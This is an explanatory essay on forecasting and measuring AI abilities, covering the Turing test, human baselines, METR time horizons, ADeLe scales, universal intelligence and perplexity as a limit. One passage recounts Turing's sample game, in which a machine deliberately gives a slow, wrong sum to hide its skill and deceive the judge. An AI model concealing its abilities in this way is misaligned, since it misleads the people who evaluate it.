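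Machines can also pass a threshold without an ability that seems essential for it. Go programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a tactic human players would have noticed. Anyone who expected programs to learn to defend against this tactic before beating a champion would have forecast the victory too late.

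One commenter on the LessWrong post defended "human level" as shorthand for a system that is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than people overall, but admitted that such a system may never exist. Attempts to define the term precisely have produced very demanding standards. Another commenter, who has a physics degree from a leading research university, doubted their own ability to pass the test that the forecasting site Metaculus uses in a question about machines matching human intelligence.

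Specific thresholds are not always easier to forecast. Someone still has to work out which abilities AI research requires, and the Go example shows how easily people get such a list wrong. Many thresholds also still depend on a comparison with humans. Saying that AI has doubled the speed of research requires knowing how fast people would have worked without it, which becomes harder to estimate once nearly all researchers use AI.

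## Ways to measure machine abilities, with and without a human yardstick

Forecasting when AI will reach a threshold requires a way to measure how close it is now. When James Watt sold steam engines in the 1780s, he rated them in horsepower because his customers knew how much work a horse could do. The engines did not have to resemble horses in any other way. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites Watt's unit as a model for putting people and machines on common scales.

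Using people as a unit of measurement in this way is different from defining a machine's intelligence by how closely it resembles a person. The numbers are hard to interpret if the unit is poor, but a poor definition can rule out abilities that a machine really has.

### Imitating a person

Alan Turing's 1950 test comes closest to defining machine intelligence by human behavior. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In Turing's sample conversation, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. An instant correct answer would reveal the machine, so it does better by hiding its skill at arithmetic.

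Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this a strong objection to his imitation game, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could pass anyway. On this view, passing is good evidence of intelligence, but failing is only weak evidence that a machine lacks it.

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test detects human quirks. He imagined an island where the only flying things are seagulls. Two philosophers there define flight by a "seagull test", which a machine passes if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail. French thought a judge could catch any machine in the same way, by asking how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal and comparing its answer with a survey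 of people. He thought only something that had lived a human life would have the right associations. Language models weaken that prediction because they pick up many human associations from text, but his point about what the test measures still holds.

In a 2025 Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses internet slang. Without that role, they picked it 36% of the time. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from the role it was given.

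The Turing test has been a poor forecasting tool. Turing expected that by about 2000 a typical judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He was about two decades too early. When GPT-4.5 passed decisively, the news attracted little attention, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Employers and governments learned almost nothing from the result about what work the model could do.

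### Average human scores

Many benchmarks list an average human score next to the models' scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues report that the leading models score 85% to 88%. Whether this means the models have passed expert level depends on who took the test and how.

Romero and colleagues list the usual faults. Researchers often recruit whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. The samples are small and come mostly from rich, Western, educated populations. People and models do not always answer the same questions, and many reports give no margin of error. Suppose 30 people average 70% on a test, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% margin of error for the average is

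1.96 × 15 ÷ √30 ≈ 5.4 points

so a model that scores 74% may be no better than the average member of the group the researchers sampled. A larger sample would shrink the margin, but a thousand graduate students would still reveal little about the rest of humanity.

A human average also depends on both how hard the questions are and who answers them, so a score of 70% could come from experts on hard questions or schoolchildren on easy ones. When models approach 100%, researchers usually switch to a harder benchmark, where the old human average does not apply.

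Percentage scores are also a poor basis for forecasts because they have no natural unit. A rise from 40% to 50% might mean that a model has learned one trick that solves a batch of similar questions, or that it has improved in many ways. The people who chose the questions also determined, usually without meaning to, where scores would rise quickly. Percentages are safer for ranking models than for measuring how fast they improve.

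### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from that time.

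Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the details. The version of the test that METR used until May 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and a program scores each result. Several engineers attempt a task, typically four, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it could not get usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. The curve for a model is

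ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2^8 = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same model succeeds at 92% of 16-minute tasks. For an 80% success rate, though, the horizon is only about 52 minutes, so nobody should hand this model four-hour jobs and expect them all to come back finished.

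A model also tends either to succeed at a particular task nearly every time or to fail nearly every time, so the 50% figure does not mean that it has an even chance on each task. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. METR's basic formula would predict about 60% if every run were independent. Human working time only partly explains which tasks a model succeeds at and which it fails.

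This measure rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model can use any method, and METR ignores how long the model takes. GPT-4's horizon was four minutes. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or every 89 days counting only from 2024.

Some short-range forecasts based on this trend have been respectable. In January 2026 the record time horizon was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours by early March, and she then raised her year-end guess to more than 100. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according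 to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

Assuming a 40-hour work week, the long-run trend was too low for this model by a factor of about two, and Cotra's second guess was too high by more than that. The comparison is rough because METR had added new tasks by then. Still, a factor of two is one doubling, or an error of a few months at recent rates. Forecasts from brain anchors have missed by many years, though they were for something much further in the future.

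### Where time horizons fail

The estimates are less reliable for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most when the piece was published, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of those 14 were cybersecurity and machine learning exercises, which developers already train their models to do.

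*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every set of assumptions, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's timings were off by the typical difference between two engineers, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed of improvement is therefore better established than any claim that a given model can do tasks of a particular length, such as 12 hours.

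Equal steps on the chart also do not always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could also stay flat or rise sharply over some range of tasks longer than any METR has used so far.

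A bigger question is whether the horizons apply outside software. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, how long humans took had little connection with whether a model succeeded, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar finding for a broad range of paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure for research work and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the projections from scores on a separate index of capabilities, not from direct measurements by METR, so the conversion may explain part of the gap, but a factor of 33 is hard to explain that way alone. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and often no program can check the result.

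METR's November update added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results were worse than a forecaster would have expected from the work-week figure alone.

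### Demand scales

A time horizon reduces a task to one number, while ADeLe, a system that Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses 18. ADeLe rates how much each test question demands of abilities such as attention, quantitative reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and how much knowledge of various subjects it requires. A language model assigns the ratings by following published rules, on scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Researchers then measure how a system's success rate falls as each demand rises. This gives them a profile of the system's abilities, which they can use to predict its performance on new questions with known demands. A profile suits machines with uneven abilities better than an overall score, which can hide a weakness in one area.

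In ADeLe's original form, level 3 in attention and level 3 in knowledge need not be equally difficult for people. Romero and colleagues try to fix this by tying the levels to the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that 2% of people can solve is at level

−log10(0.02) ≈ 1.7

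Each step up the scale makes success ten times rarer, so one person in ten solves a question at level 1 and one in a thousand solves a question at level 3. (Romero and colleagues also use an older version of the formula that adds half a level and would put the same question at 2.2.)

When they compared ADeLe's ratings with estimated human success rates, no single base fitted every ability. If everyone can solve a question at level 0, the fitted bases imply very different things about level 3:

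| Demand | Fitted base | People who solve a level-3 question |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much work the question involves) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension | about 1 | nearly everyone |

A model at level 3 in both attention and knowledge would be far more unusual, by human standards, for its attention than for its knowledge. The comprehension scale has a base near 1, so its ratings have almost no connection with how many people succeed, and it needs harder questions or better rules.

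The weak point is p, because nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues instead asked language models to estimate how the world would do from the results of the people who took them. They checked the method by having models predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, such as the younger test-takers. On an open test of reasoning, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.92 to 0.98. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the predictions worse on that test. Extrapolating from schoolchildren to everyone alive is harder still, and this check cannot measure how well that works.

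A scale based on the human population also has an upper limit. With B = 10 and eight billion people, a question that exactly one person could solve would be at level 9.9. If nobody can solve a question, p is zero and the formula gives no level. A question that few people can solve isn't always difficult for a machine. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers within ten seconds, for example, would rank very high, but it is easy for a computer.

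### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that does not mention people at all. They describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit program has a weight of 1/32,768. Simple environments therefore count for much more, but an agent still needs to cope with a great variety of environments to score highly.

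Nobody can calculate this number for any real system. The calculation requires finding the shortest program for each environment, which means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever produce the right output. Knowing which of them will stop means solving the halting problem, which no program can do in general. Researchers can estimate the score by testing an agent on a random sample of small programs, but they have done this only with very simple agents. The definition has so far contributed little to forecasting.

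The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine, but their formula does not specify which one to use. Any universal machine can run another's programs with an interpreter, so the values of K on two machines differ by at most the length of the interpreter. But even a 10-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, with a contrived reference machine, a trivial program can get nearly the highest possible score while AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had designed to be optimal, gets nearly the lowest.

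Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to presenting universal intelligence as neutral, because they think any idea of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Legg and Hutter removed people from the definition, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, and that choice determines which environments count as simple and therefore which skills matter.

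### Perplexity

A measure that needs no human test-takers and is easy to calculate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p1, p2 and so on to the N tokens that actually appear, then

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose a language model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

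On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as a possible yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

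Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it changes smoothly as models improve, any company can calculate it, and scaling laws such as the Chinchilla formula predict it before training starts. The other measures are harder to forecast.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in a reply published four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, as his figures for the three versions of Claude Sonnet illustrate. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later training in which models practise on problems. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

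Perplexity per token also can't be compared directly between models that split text differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each 1/4. Both assign the word the same overall probability, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second has a perplexity of 4. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also have to agree on a text that no model has trained on.

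A more basic difficulty with defining a limit by human ability is that people are bad at predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models did it better than people. By this measure, machines became superhuman years ago, when they could do very little useful work. Companies would still have to work out separately what a perplexity of, say, 4 means for a model's ability to do research or carry out cyberattacks.

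*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions and reaches a similar but more general verdict. Chen rates the ability to predict as the best basis for comparing people with AI, but says it fails to explain how predictions lead to useful action. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. This makes the definition more plausible, but it also makes intelligence harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as a benefit.

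### The case for the human yardstick

François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, argues that general intelligence can only be measured relative to some range of tasks, and that the range should be a human one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Skill alone is a poor guide because a developer can raise it with more data or build it in.

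Part of Chollet's case rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. All problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a person asked to predict the next digit of a sequence that begins 0, 1, 0, 1 will say 0, but for every possible sequence that continues the pattern, another breaks it. Over all of them, the person does no better than someone tossing a coin. Intelligence therefore helps only with certain kinds of problems. Chollet compares it to physical fitness, which means fitness for what human bodies do, not for living at the bottom of the sea. He thinks people can recognise and evaluate general intelligence only within the range of problems they deal with themselves.

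This is a strong argument against a completely neutral measure, but a weaker one against Legg and Hutter, whose formula gives more weight to simple environments. They can reply that the real world is orderly and that this order, not humanity, determines which problems matter. Chollet can answer that "simple" depends on the reference machine, and that people will judge any choice of machine by whether the results make sense to them. But his argument shows only that a measure needs some range of tasks. A range that includes predicting how proteins fold or navigating by echoes would satisfy the theorems as well as a range of human tasks would.

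The practical reasons for preferring human tasks seem stronger. A government planning for unemployment, for example, needs to know about human work, so it can't rely on a measure that leaves people out. Romero and colleagues, who criticise existing human baselines at length, still consider comparison with people essential for deciding what AI can automate and for explaining risks to policymakers and the public. Most voters can understand and argue about the claim that a machine finishes jobs that take an engineer a week, but not the claim that its perplexity is 4.

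Familiar units can also mislead. Chen complains that journalists report AI's results on IQ tests and college entrance exams as if they meant the same thing as a student's results. Time horizons are less likely to mislead because they name the task and the unit, but readers could still take "a week's work" to mean any week's work, which METR's new tasks show would be a mistake.

### Shrinking intelligence and moving goalposts

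The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks measuring minds by tasks does a different kind of harm. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor), she objects to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's definition of superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people "on a vast array of tasks". She says machines have been superhuman since the Colossus computer broke codes in the Second World War, if the standard is speed at a single task. Nobody calls an aeroplane or a cheetah superhuman for being fast. She fears that people who hear the word applied to a tool will come to see themselves as slow, unreliable machines for completing tasks and forget that human intelligence includes playing with a child or acting with courage.

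Vallor's worry applies to human yardsticks as much as to machine-centred ones. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which uses people as the standard but counts only their paid work. Playing with a child, for example, counts only if someone is paid to do it. Vallor also ties intelligence to consciousness and feeling, which tests of ability are not designed to detect. One can accept her point and still use these tests, as long as one doesn't call a time horizon a measure of intelligence.

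She also accuses OpenAI of moving the goalposts, since AGI used to mean a machine equivalent to a human mind. The more common accusation is that people raise the standard as machines improve. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine acquires an ability people thought was uniquely human, they decide the ability was merely mechanical. Chess seemed a good test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to a friend of Scientific American's writer, most people in 1995 would have called the AI of 2025 humanlike, or even superhuman.

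Both accusations are partly right, but changing the test is sometimes justified. People treated chess as a test of general intelligence because humans who play it well usually have other intellectual abilities. Deep Blue won without any of those abilities, which showed that chess was a bad test for machines, so it was reasonable to look for a better one. It is less reasonable to reject every test once a machine passes it without explaining what the machine lacks, or to switch to an easier goal and call it by the old name. Critics and companies could both avoid suspicion by stating before a test what passing it would show.

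Money already depends on such a statement. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The charter's definition does not specify which people a system must outperform, whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages, or how much human supervision is allowed. If the panel settled these points only after OpenAI made its claim, it would be setting the criteria while already judging the claim.
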